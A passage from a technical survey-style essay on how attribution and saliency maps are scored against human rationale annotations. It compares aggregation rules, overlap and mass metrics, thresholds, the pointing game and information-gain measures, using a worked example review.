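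The best rule depends partly on the errors annotators make. If three annotators each mark an irrelevant word 10% of the time, independently of each other, a majority vote includes that word 3% of the time and the union includes it 27% of the time. But if each overlooks a relevant word 40% of the time, a majority vote misses it 35% of the time and the union only 6%. Omissions seem to have been the larger problem in Li and colleagues' hospital records, where a second annotator found much that the first had left out. In such a dataset, a majority vote would discard a lot of good evidence.

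A majority vote can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a review says "great" twice and "loved it" once. If three annotators each mark a different one of these, every annotation is sufficient for a positive label, but no word has a majority, so the reference is empty.

The word "majority" has no fixed meaning. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) includes a word if at least half of the annotators who gave a rationale marked it. Some HateXplain posts have only two rationales, so a single mark is enough and the majority is the union. For the film reviews in ERASER, the majority of two annotators was apparently the words that both had marked.

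*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compares the union, meaning every word marked by at least one annotator, with the words that all annotators marked. The researchers trained four language models on HateXplain, three times each, and tested sufficiency by measuring how much confidence in the correct label fell when the models saw only the selected words. It fell less with the union for all four models. Training the models' attention on the union also mostly gave better results. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the disputed words are useful. They are probably right, but the union also leaves the model with more of the original post, which could explain some of the smaller drop in confidence.

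Graded shares keep more of the information, but they measure importance less well than they appear to. "Is" has a share of 0.33 because one of the three annotators marked whole phrases, not because anyone considered it a third as important as "superb". With three annotators, a share can take only four values, and a word that one person marked carelessly gets the same share as an important word that only one person noticed.

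Mathew and colleagues use a graded annotation to train models. They average the annotators' marks for each word and apply a softmax, which turns the averages into positive weights that add up to 1. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the words with the highest averages. At a temperature of 1, the five unmarked words in the invented review would receive 45% of the total weight. At 0.2, they would receive 3%, and "superb" alone would receive 79%. Mathew and colleagues noticed that marked and unmarked words could end up with similar weights, and tuned the temperature to prevent this. Their reference therefore depends on the temperature as well as on the annotators' marks.

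### The evidence for graded annotations

*Disagreeing Rationales* compares these rules most directly and concludes that "softer" annotations generally give better results. It trains classifiers on HateXplain and HateBRXplain with two existing methods that use human rationales to guide a model's attention weights, which then serve as the model's explanation. The first method trains the model to predict hidden parts of the rationales, then trains it on the labels. The second, supervised attention, trains the model on the rationales and labels at the same time.

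The table shows the main scores for supervised attention. Overlap and F1 compare the words the model selected with those humans marked, and the ranking score rises when the model gives marked words higher weights. Higher is better for all three.

| Rationales used in training | HateXplain: overlap | F1 | Ranking | HateBRXplain: overlap | F1 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
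| Union | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Random words | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Graded, version 1 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Graded, version 2 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The two graded versions differ in the formula that penalises the model for departing from the human shares. Version 1 has the best F1 and ranking scores on HateXplain, but the majority annotation scores best on all three measures on HateBRXplain. On HateXplain, the two graded versions score much further apart than the better one and the majority do, so the choice of formula seems to matter more than whether the annotation is graded.

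In *Disagreeing Rationales*, training on randomly sampled words gave the best overlap on HateXplain, 0.56. This is the most awkward result for the paper's conclusion. The paper counts random words and the union among its softer annotations, so the score nominally supports its preference for them, but a random selection does not preserve anyone's disagreement. If random words can score best, either the overlap score is a poor guide or differences of this size are noise.

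The differences between scores as close as 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56 may be noise, because each model was trained with a single fixed random seed and another run could change their order. The paper's significance tests don't settle this, since they compare metrics rather than kinds of annotation. The results for the other training method are also inconclusive. On HateXplain, graded annotations raised its overlap from 0.14 to 0.50 but lowered its ranking score from 0.75 to 0.44.

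The evidence is somewhat better for graded labels. With supervised attention on HateXplain, training models on each label's share of the votes raised their score for matching those shares from 0.64 to about 0.70. The gain is modest, and the score measures exactly what the models were trained to predict.

Even a clear win would reveal little about how to evaluate attribution methods. The models were trained to make their attention resemble human marks, so a high score mainly shows that the training worked. An attribution method applied to an ordinary classifier has had no such training. *Disagreeing Rationales* warns that attention may not reflect how a model reaches its prediction, and leaves gradient methods and LIME to future work. To test whether graded annotations are a better reference for those methods, researchers could combine some annotators' marks under each rule and see which result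 best predicts the remaining annotators' marks.

### One gold answer or several

A single gold answer is easiest to defend when the evidence is in one place. If only one sentence in an article refutes a claim, an annotator who marks a different sentence has probably made a mistake, and a majority vote will usually correct it. A fixed answer also lets research groups compare their results. Keeping every mark preserves the careless ones along with the thoughtful ones.

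A majority vote is harder to justify when people have different reasons. It may combine parts of several explanations into one that nobody gave, and it favours people whose marks resemble everyone else's. Jakobsen and colleagues found that white annotators' rationales were on average more similar to those of other demographic groups, and young Black annotators' rationales less similar, although this did not hold for the common-sense questions. A majority vote on such data would discard more of the young Black annotators' marks, even though they had chosen the same label as the others.

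Muhumuza and colleagues make a similar argument about labels. Their classifier was right on about 80% of the HateXplain posts with a unanimous label, but on only 58% of the others. Training on the shares of votes did not help. They conclude that the problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target. However, their test is a little unfair to the alternatives because it counts the majority's label as correct, so a model that gives the minority's answer on a split post is always marked wrong.

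The most important objection to using a single answer for attribution is that a model may rely on any one of several good reasons. A map that matches one annotator's complete reason should not lose points because two others preferred a different one. Chiang and Lee's best-match scoring avoids this and works well if all the annotators are careful. If some are careless, it scores poor methods too highly, because matching one poor annotation is enough, and each additional annotator makes such a match more likely.

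The way to combine annotations should depend on why the annotators disagree, rather than on a general preference for hard or graded annotations. If the disagreement comes from occasional stray marks, a majority vote is suitable. If annotators agree on the evidence but not on where it ends, each feature can be graded by the share of annotators who marked it. If they have different reasons for the label, their annotations should be kept separate. Researchers often won't know which cause is most common, so they should publish each person's marks and check whether attribution methods rank differently when scored against the features most annotators marked and against those any annotator marked. This check requires no new annotation if the dataset already has several annotators.

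## Scoring an attribution against a human annotation

A majority vote on the invented review leaves two marked words, "acting" and "superb". To find out whether method P or method Q agrees better with that annotation, a researcher has to turn each method's eight scores into one number. This can take five steps: dealing with negative scores, merging the scores of word pieces or pixels, rescaling them, choosing a threshold, and comparing the result with the annotation. Each of the first four steps can change the outcome.

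### Preparing the scores

If P reports only the size of each effect, its raw score for "drags" could have been −0.20. If the researcher takes absolute values, "drags" is P's second most important word. If the researcher drops negative scores, "acting" moves up to second and P's top two words match the annotation exactly. Keeping the minus sign is a problem for any score based on shares, because the marked words then account for 0.70 out of a total of 0.60, or 117%.

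Since the annotators marked only evidence for the positive label, dropping negative scores leaves only the kind of evidence they marked. Absolute values would suit an annotation that covers evidence both for and against the label. The choice also depends on the attribution method. Boggust and colleagues took absolute values for plain gradients but kept only the image patches to which LIME gave a positive score. A pixel's gradient is negative when brightening the pixel would lower the class score, which doesn't mean that the pixel is evidence against the class.

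Merging is necessary because language models split many words into pieces, while people mark whole words. If a model splits "drags" into "drag" and "s" and P gives each piece 0.10, adding them gives 0.20, but averaging them or taking the larger gives 0.10, the same as "acting". Adding therefore favours words that the model splits into many pieces. On images, a gradient method produces three numbers per pixel, one for each colour. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) uses the number with the largest absolute value.

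Rescaling puts methods with different units on a common scale. Dividing every score by the total or by the highest score leaves the order of the words and their shares unchanged. Subtracting the lowest score first changes the shares. On the review, it would raise the share on the marked words from 0.70 to 0.79 for P and from 0.60 to 0.76 for Q, narrowing the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.03.

Some comparisons also need a threshold that separates highlighted words from the rest. A simple rule is to keep as many words as the annotators marked, which again leaves P with "superb" and "drags" and Q with "superb" and "acting".

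### Five ways to compare

| Score | How it works | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | Words in both sets, divided by words in at least one | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Precision averaged over the whole ranking, as recall rises to 1 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game | Whether the top-scoring word is marked | hit | hit |
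| Share of mass | Total score on marked words, divided by total score | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Q does better on the first three scores, and the two methods tie on the pointing game. P does better on share of mass because Q puts 0.40 of its total on unmarked words, half of that on "is". Overlap is the more relevant score if users see only a few highlighted words, but share of mass is more relevant if they see a full heat map, because it better reflects how much of the colour falls on unmarked words.

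Intersection over union (IoU) is high only when a selection matches the annotation in both content and size. For a single input, token F1 ranks methods in the same order as IoU, because it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). The "IOU F1" used by DeYoung and colleagues can rank them differently. They count a selected passage as a match only if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5, and then calculate F1 from the matches.

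DeYoung and colleagues used the film reviews in ERASER to compare two versions of a model that selects its own rationales. One was trained on human rationales and the other only on labels. The version trained on rationales scored higher on IOU F1 (0.124 against 0.012) but lower on token F1 (0.285 against 0.322). The version trained only on labels probably picked scattered words that matched many marked words but rarely covered half a phrase.

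On images, intersection over union favours maps that fill the whole object. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that a classifier may need only part of the object. They propose two alternatives, the share of the map's mass that lies inside the mask and a rank score. For a mask of 1,000 pixels, the rank score is the proportion of the map's 1,000 highest pixels that lie inside the mask. The mass score does not require the map to match the object's outline. Arras and colleagues say the same of the rank score, but a map gets a perfect rank score only if its 1,000 highest pixels are exactly the pixels in the mask.

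The share of mass has the opposite weakness, since it does not reward coverage. A method that gave its entire score to "superb" would get 1.00 even though it missed "acting". Large annotations also make high shares easy to reach. If a box covers 60% of a photograph, a map with the same value everywhere scores 0.60.

The area under the precision–recall curve needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. However, the score for random guessing depends on how much of the text people marked. Putting the eight words of the review in random order would give 0.43 on average. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, random scores got 0.014 on the long medical articles and 0.594 on the short common-sense questions. LIME got 0.544 on those questions, which is worse than random, and 0.280 on film reviews, which is slightly better than random (0.259). Averages across datasets are therefore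 hard to interpret unless researchers also report the random score.

### Variants of the pointing game

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* introduced the pointing game as a fair way to compare different kinds of map, because it needs little processing. A map's highest point counts as a hit if it lies on an object of the right category, and a method's accuracy is its share of hits. One point is weak evidence about a single map, so the game is useful only over many images.

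Even the simple pointing game now has settings to choose. *There and Back Again* (2020) accepts a point within 15 pixels of the object and averages the accuracy over categories. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) presents a method whose masks are either on or off, so they have no highest point. To create one, it adds up masks of four sizes and blurs the sum, so the location of the highest point depends partly on the blur.

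The pointing game can also be too easy. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image scores well. *There and Back Again* therefore also reports results on a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) makes the pointing game stricter by measuring the share of all points above a threshold that fall inside the object's box. This again requires choosing a threshold, and the choice affects which method wins. The paper's own method scores higher than Guided Grad-CAM, which combines a coarse Grad-CAM map with fine gradient detail, only when the threshold is loose enough to keep about 67% of the map's energy.

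### How many features to keep

Q scores much higher than P on overlap only when each method keeps exactly two words. If each keeps one word, both have an intersection over union of 1/2. If each keeps three, both have 2/3, because P now includes "acting" and Q adds "is".

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six attribution methods on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, while varying k, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each method kept. The dataset's examples average 21 tokens, of which annotators highlighted about four. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both work by removing parts of the text, agreed better with the annotators at small values of k. Gradient-based methods needed a larger k to agree about as well.

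Agreement also generally rose with k, since any two selections must overlap more as they approach the whole sentence. Earlier studies disagreed about whether gradient or removal methods match human annotations better, perhaps partly because they used different values of k.

Kamp and colleagues propose setting k for each map from its own scores. Their rule keeps a token if it scores higher than both its neighbours and the sentence average. On the review, this rule selects "drags" and "superb" for P and "acting" and "superb" for Q, provided the end of the sentence counts as a low neighbour. Q scores "is" above average, but the rule excludes it because both its neighbours score higher.

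The rule kept an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. It raised agreement with the other methods by only 0.01 for Integrated Gradients and 0.02 for a related gradient method compared with a fixed k of 4, and it brought no improvement above a k of 5. It is therefore most useful when nobody knows how many words people would mark. It also suits annotators who mark single words better than those who mark whole phrases, like annotator C. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) refines the rule and notes that earlier versions did not explicitly handle negative scores.

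For images, Boggust and colleagues tried several thresholds, such as one standard deviation above the map's average or a fixed percentage of the pixels. A stricter threshold tends to raise precision and lower recall. A fixed percentage penalises photographs with large objects, because a small selection of pixels cannot cover them. Boggust and colleagues designed their scores for sorting a model's predictions, and they advise comparing scores only under the same thresholding rule. They also advise against using the scores to rank attribution methods, because smooth regions like Grad-CAM's often score higher than scattered pixels.

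### Mask, box, boundary or point

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, study these choices together. They define an evaluation by its configuration: the attribution method, the form of the annotation, the metric, whether the metric is soft or hard, and, if it is hard, the threshold. A hard version reduces the attribution map to its highest-scoring pixels, while a soft version uses all the values.

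The hard and soft versions of intersection over union can rank two maps differently, even in an example of only eight words. For each word, the soft version takes the smaller and the larger of the map's value and the annotation's value, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. P scores 0.30 and Q scores 0.25 under the soft version, compared with 0.33 and 1.00 under the hard version. If each map is first divided by its highest score, Q again ranks above P, with a soft score of 0.58 against 0.47.

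Karagoz and colleagues used intersection over union, the pointing game, the share of attribution mass inside the annotation, and the Hausdorff distance. The hard version of the Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point in either the highlighted area or the annotation to the nearest point in the other. They also defined a score for mass outside the annotation but left it out of the rankings because it equals 1 minus the share inside.

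They used four datasets: 140 test images of flat shapes, 210 of three-dimensional shapes, 1,000 brain MRI slices, and 50 lung CT scans from the MosMed collection. From the mask of each object or lesion, they derived a boundary, a box and a small central point. After examining the behaviour of 15 attribution methods, they chose four whose maps have different shapes: Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient.

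For each method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four annotation forms by average standardised score, once using soft metrics and once using hard metrics that kept the top 10% of the map. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is fully reversed. Averaged over the four methods, tau was 0.67 for the flat shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the lung scans. The best-matching form changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the three-dimensional shapes and three on the lung scans.

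The figure of −0.17 is less striking than it looks because it averages a complete reversal for Guided Grad-CAM, a nearly unchanged order for the plain gradient (0.67), and values of 0 and −0.33 for the other two methods. Some of the orders also depend on tiny differences. For Integrated Gradients on the lung scans, the boundary scored 0.469 and the mask 0.462 under soft scoring. When Karagoz and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 50 scans, the mask stayed among that method's top two forms in only 65% of the resamples.

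"Best-matching" is also relative here. For each annotation form, the published scores of the four methods add up to zero, so each score measures a method's performance relative to the other three. Grad-CAM's best-matching form is the one on which it has the greatest advantage over the other methods, even if its map overlaps more with another form. Replacing one of those methods could change the result.

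The same scores also show whether the configuration changes which method wins. The table gives the method with the highest average score, first under soft and then under hard scoring.

| Annotation form | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes | Brain scans | Lung scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Integrated Gradients / Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients / Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | Gradient / Gradient |
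| Box | Integrated Gradients / Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients / Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | Gradient / Gradient |
| Boundary | Guided Grad-CAM / Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients / Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | Gradient / Gradient |
| Point | Integrated Gradients / Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM / Grad-CAM | Gradient / Grad-CAM |

In nine of the sixteen combinations, soft and hard scoring favour different methods. The form of the annotation affects which method wins on the shapes but not on the brain scans, where Guided Grad-CAM wins every soft comparison and Grad-CAM wins every hard one. The lung scans have the lowest tau but one of the more stable winners, the plain gradient, which wins seven of eight comparisons.

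Karagoz and colleagues also varied the threshold from the top 1% of the map to all of it. The Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive, and the pointing game hardly changed, since discarding low attribution values doesn't move the highest one. Their tables list a "stable" range of thresholds for each score, meaning the range where the score stays close to its value when the whole image is highlighted. Every attribution method gives the same selection when the whole image is highlighted, so a threshold in the stable range isn't necessarily a safe choice.

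They recommend reporting how results vary with the threshold, using both soft and hard versions and more than one kind of metric, and matching the metric to the shape of the explanation. They suggest overlap with a region for compact maps, and point or mass scores for maps that are diffuse or follow edges. The first two recommendations are sound. The third is risky when comparing methods, because each method would be judged by the score that suits it. It seems better to choose the annotation form and metric to suit the map's purpose, and then apply them to every method.

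The study probably understates how much the annotation matters, because it derives all four forms from one mask. A person asked to click on the most important point of a dog might choose its face, while the point computed from the mask lies near the middle of its body. Two people might also draw different masks, as the radiologists who outlined chest X-rays did, but the study does not test how results change with the annotator.

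### Explanations made of pairs

A map with one score per word can show that "acting" and "superb" both matter, but not that they matter together. Some newer methods score pairs instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which a model compares a claim about the Rodney King riots with a piece of evidence. An explanation that scores single words might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A word-pair explanation might link "USA" in the claim to "California" in the evidence, and a span explanation might link "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County".

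Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, score such explanations at two levels. At the interaction level, they compare the ranked pairs with pairs that people marked. At the token level, they split the pairs into words and compare those with the words in the human pairs. Both scores are average precision, a standard way to calculate the area under the precision–recall curve. Ordinary rationales can be used only for the token-level comparison, because they do not record which words an annotator saw as belonging together.

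One span pair may contain ten words, while the top item of an ordinary explanation contains one. Sun and colleagues therefore count the distinct words in the top-ranked span pairs and add items to the other explanations until they contain the same number. Otherwise, span explanations could look better just because they show more of the text.

The table gives their results for BERT on natural language inference, with explanations based on attention weights. Scores are percentages.

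| Explanation | Interaction level | Random | Token level | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | – | – | 77.6 | 76.3 |
| Word pairs | 37.0 | 23.4 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| Span pairs | 57.4 | 33.8 | 78.3 | 77.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the lower interaction-level scores that methods find important words more easily than they pair them up, but a comparison with random selection suggests otherwise. Span pairs based on attention, which gave the most favourable result, beat random selection by almost 24 points at the interaction level but by little more than one point at the token level. Random words presumably do so well at the token level because the sentences are short and the human spans cover much of them. But span pairs based on Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many subsets of the text, scored 30.2 at the interaction level, below random selection.

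For models that match images with captions, *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) adapts the pointing game to interactions between image and text. In its example, an image contains a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and the text mentions only the banana and the cat. The score is the share of the total size of all interactions that comes from positive interactions between the text and the two mentioned objects and negative interactions between the text and the other two, so it depends on sign as well as location.

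The researchers decide in advance which sign is correct, so the score depends on how they think the model should behave. If a model has learned that cats and balls often appear together, an explanation that correctly reports a positive link between the ball and the word "cat" loses points.

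## Measuring agreement in bits

Overlap scores usually need a threshold, and share of mass gives full credit to a method that puts all its attribution on one marked word. Information gain avoids both problems by treating an attribution map as a prediction of which features people will mark. A map scores well if it gives the features people marked a higher probability than a baseline that ignores the particular input.

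On the invented review, the three annotators made six marks in total: three on "superb", two on "acting" and one on "is". A mark picked at random therefore falls on "superb" with probability 1/2, on "acting" with probability 1/3 and on "is" with probability 1/6. Methods P and Q gave the eight words positive scores that add up to 1, so their maps can serve as predictions of where that mark will fall. The simplest baseline gives every word a probability of 1/8. The formula is:

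information gain = average over all marks of log2(map's probability for the marked word / baseline's probability for it)

A gain of one bit means that the marks were, on geometric average, twice as probable under the map as under the baseline. A negative gain means that the baseline predicted the marks better.

| Word | Share of marks | Gain per mark, P | Gain per mark, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1/2 | 2.26 | 1.36 |
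| acting | 1/3 | −0.32 | 1.16 |
| is | 1/6 | −2.64 | 0.68 |
| Weighted average | | 0.58 | 1.18 |

P predicts "superb" better than Q does, but it gives "acting" and "is" less probability than the baseline does. Giving 0.20 to "drags", which nobody marked, also lowers P's information gain, because that 0.20 could have gone to marked words. Share of mass favoured P by 0.70 to 0.60, but information gain favours Q because the logarithm heavily penalises a map that gives a marked word almost no probability.

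### Entropy and divergence

A map can gain at most 1.54 bits on this review, because the marks fall on more than one word. Entropy measures how spread out the marks are. It equals −Σ p log2 p, where p is each word's share of the marks, and here it is 1.46 bits. The uniform baseline has an entropy of 3 bits, since identifying one of eight equally likely words takes three yes-or-no questions. The maximum gain is the difference between the two entropies, and a map reaches it only if its probabilities equal the shares of the marks.

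The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction q falls short of that ideal:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log2(p / q)

It is 0.96 bits for P and 0.36 for Q. If b is the baseline, information gain is the baseline's divergence minus the map's:

information gain = D(p‖b) − D(p‖q)

This gives 1.54 − 0.96 = 0.58 for P and 1.54 − 0.36 = 1.18 for Q. Both measures rank the methods in the same order, but information gain has a meaningful zero. It is also easier to estimate. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2014) points out that information gain can be averaged directly over the observed marks, while the divergence requires an estimate of the distribution behind them. This advantage matters most for images, where the marks cover a tiny fraction of the pixels.

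Kümmerer and colleagues also found two measures called "KL divergence" in research on gaze. One compares the whole map with a heat map of fixations, as in the formula above. The other compares the map's values at the points where people looked with its values elsewhere. This second measure gives a good map the same score as its inverse, in which high values become low and low values become high.

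KL divergence is not symmetric. D(q‖p) is infinite for both P and Q, because each gives some probability to words that nobody marked. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

It lies between 0 and 1 bit, with lower values better, and is 0.24 for P and 0.12 for Q. It stays finite even when a map gives a marked word zero probability, which makes it convenient for maps with many zeros. However, it also limits the penalty for a confident mistake, and the result no longer shows how much better the map is than a baseline.

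### Predicting where people look

Kümmerer and colleagues developed their approach for saliency models, which predict where people look in a picture when they have no particular task. By 2014 there were more than 50 such models, and some researchers thought the models were approaching the limit set by differences between people. Kümmerer and colleagues tested this on 463 photographs from a standard eye-tracking collection.

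| Prediction | Bits per fixation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every point equally likely | 0 | 0% |
| Centre bias | 0.89 | 42% |
| Best saliency model | 1.29 | 62% |
| Other people's fixations on the same photograph | 2.1 | 100% |

A model that always identified the correct quarter of the picture would score 2 bits, so people's fixations are fairly predictable from other people's. The best model captured 62% of this information. But a map of where people had looked in all the other photographs, mostly near the centre, captured 42% without using the photograph itself. The best model explained only 34% of the roughly 1.20 bits that centre bias did not account for.

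In a second collection, random cropping had removed the effect of photographers' habit of centring their subjects. The best model tested on it explained 22% of what centre bias left unexplained. The best model on the first collection could not be tested here because its code was not yet available.

The 2015 journal article *Information-theoretic model comparison unifies saliency metrics* argues that existing scores disagree because they assume different definitions of a saliency map. For example, some require a model to account for centre bias, while others penalise it for doing so. *DeepGaze II* gives the article's main finding as saliency models explaining no more than a third of the explainable information, which matches the preprint's 34%. It also reports that a later model, DeepGaze I, explained 56%.

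Text needs its own equivalent of the centre-bias baseline. Suppose that, across other reviews, annotators mark content words such as "plot" and "superb" three times as often as function words such as "the" and "is". A baseline that uses only this difference gains 0.32 bits over the uniform one on the invented review. Over this new baseline, P gains 0.26 bits, Q gains 0.86 and the maximum is 1.22. The difference between P and Q stays the same, but P's share of the maximum falls from 38% to 22%. A method that merely favours content words would score quite well against the uniform baseline but gain nothing over this one.

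### The human ceiling

The maximum of 1.54 bits is not a fair estimate of how well people predict each other, because the marks used to predict each annotator include that annotator's own. Estimating the human ceiling requires predicting each annotator's marks from everyone else's.

For the review, the prediction could give three quarters of its weight to the other two annotators' pooled marks and spread the remaining quarter evenly over all eight words. Neither A nor B marked "is", so without that evenly spread quarter, the prediction for C would give the word a probability of zero and the average would be minus infinity. With it, the human ceiling is 0.86 bits per mark, a little over half of the 1.54 bits available when nobody is left out.

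Q's 1.18 bits exceed this ceiling because two annotators' marks only roughly predict a third's, and Q happens to give "is" a fairly high score. This doesn't show that Q is better than people at finding the evidence. With few annotators, the held-out ceiling is likely to be too low, while the maximum without holding anyone out is too high. Kümmerer and colleagues used the held-out ceiling for their 34% because it makes existing models look better. The other ceiling would have given 22%, and they thought the true value was probably in between.

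The two kinds of ceiling lead to different conclusions about current saliency models. On the MIT/Tuebingen Saliency Benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, the best model gains 1.25 bits over centre bias, which is 94% of the held-out ceiling (1.32 bits) but only 72% of the ceiling without holding anyone out (1.74 bits). On another of the benchmark's collections, *results COCO Freeview*, the best model gains 0.860 bits and the held-out ceiling is 0.867. Saliency models have improved greatly since 2014, but predicting as well as another group of people does not mean that nothing remains to be predicted.

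The ceiling also depends on how researchers smooth the human data. *DeepGaze III* predicts each person's fixations from a blurred map of everyone else's, mixed with centre bias and a uniform distribution. It uses the amount of blur and the mixing proportions that best predict the left-out fixations. Blur has no obvious counterpart for text annotations, because "the" is no more likely to be evidence when it stands next to "plot", even though neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase.

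### Models, maps and metrics

Different maps can score best on different metrics, even when all the maps come from the same prediction. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, separate three things that researchers often treat as one. The model is a probability distribution over where people will look. The metric is the score researchers use. The map is the version of the model's prediction that should score best on that metric.

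They first simulated fixations from a known distribution and derived the best map for each of seven metrics. For information gain, the best map is the distribution itself. For correlation with a blurred map of fixations, it is a blurred copy of the distribution. For a metric designed to discount centre bias, it is the distribution divided by the centre bias. No single map scored best on all seven metrics, even though every map was derived from the true distribution.

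Kümmerer and colleagues then tested six saliency models on 1,003 photographs viewed by 15 people. The ranking of the models' original maps changed from metric to metric. When they derived a suitable map from each model for each metric, the ranking was the same under all seven metrics, with DeepGaze II first. They did not retrain the models for each metric, so the earlier disagreement came from the form of the maps rather than from what the models could predict.

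The best map depends on the score, even for someone who knows the annotators perfectly. If the score were the average probability that a map gives to the marks, without the logarithm, the best map for the invented review would put all its probability on "superb". Under information gain, that map would score minus infinity, because people also marked "acting" and "is".

For attribution, this would mean first converting each method's scores into a distribution, then deriving a map for each metric. But attribution methods aren't normally designed to predict human marks, so the conversion adds something that was not in the method. It may also produce a map very different from the one users see. A good score after conversion shows that the original scores contain information about what people mark, but not that a user could see that information in the heat map.

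### Turning attribution scores into probabilities

Which method ranks higher can depend on how the scores are converted to probabilities. The table compares P and Q with the uniform baseline under four conversions. Lowering the softmax temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring words.

| Conversion | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used as they are | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
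| Softmax, temperature 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Best rescaling that never reverses the order of two words | 0.82 | 1.54 |

At a temperature of 1, both predictions are nearly uniform and P does better, mainly because of its high score for "superb". At 0.2, Q does clearly better. The last row shows the best result each method's ranking could achieve with ideal probabilities. Q reaches the maximum because it ranks the three marked words in the right order above all the others. P can't, because it ranks "drags" above "acting" and scores "is" the same as "the".

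The ideal rescaling in the last row uses the marks it has to predict, which would be cheating in a real evaluation. Kümmerer and colleagues fitted one increasing curve per saliency model for the whole collection of photographs, rather than one per photograph. Researchers could fit such a curve for each attribution method on one set of texts and calculate information gain on another. This seems fairer than using the raw scores, because methods use different scales and few are meant to give twice the score to a word that is twice as likely to be marked.

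Without this step, a saliency map can rank points well but give poor probabilities. On the MIT300 leaderboard, TranSalNet_Dense has an area under the ROC curve of 0.873, compared with 0.783 for centre bias. This area is the probability that a model ranks a point where people looked above another point. But TranSalNet_Dense has a KL divergence of 1.01, slightly worse than the 0.95 for centre bias.

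Unless they use a softmax, researchers have to decide how to handle negative scores before converting the scores to probabilities. If P's raw score for "drags" was −0.20 and researchers set it to zero, the remaining scores add up to 0.80. Dividing by that total raises P's information gain from 0.58 to 0.91 bits. Taking the absolute value instead leaves the information gain at 0.58 bits.

Zeros are even worse, because one mark on a word with zero probability makes the average infinitely bad. The usual fix is to add a small constant to every score. Suppose P had given "is" a score of zero. Adding 0.0000000001 to every score before rescaling would give P an information gain of −3.98 bits, while adding 0.001 would give −0.11, so the result would depend mostly on an arbitrary constant. Mixing the map with the baseline in a proportion fitted on other texts is safer, because that proportion reflects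 how often people mark words that the method considers irrelevant.

### Marks that depend on each other

The formula treats the six marks as independent draws, but each annotator chose a set of words. C marked "acting is superb", and knowing that C had marked "acting" and "superb" would have made "is" easy to guess. Independent draws could also easily pick "superb" twice, which a single annotator can't do.

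Pooling the marks also gives more weight to annotators who mark more words. C made three of the six marks, so C has three times A's influence. If each annotator counts equally, the shares become 0.61 for "superb", 0.28 for "acting" and 0.11 for "is". P's gain then rises from 0.58 to 1.00 bits, while Q's rises only from 1.18 to 1.23. Equal weighting is probably the better default, since marking whole phrases doesn't make someone a more reliable judge of the evidence.

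Where people look also depends strongly on where they have just looked. In the 2014 preprint, Kümmerer and colleagues found that people tend to look next at a point near the last one. Combining this tendency with centre bias gave 1.30 bits per fixation without using the photograph, marginally more than the best saliency model's 1.29. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) predicts each fixation from the picture and all earlier fixations. Its information gain adds up these conditional log-probabilities, so it does not assume that fixations are independent.

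A similar approach could work for text, predicting whether the annotator marks each word from its attribution score and whether they marked the word before it. This would account for phrases and for how many words a person marks. It would also work for an annotator who marks nothing, for whom the simple formula has no marks to average. But the baseline would also need to use whether the annotator marked the previous word. Otherwise, the attribution method would get credit for people's habit of marking words in groups, which an attribution map contains no information about.

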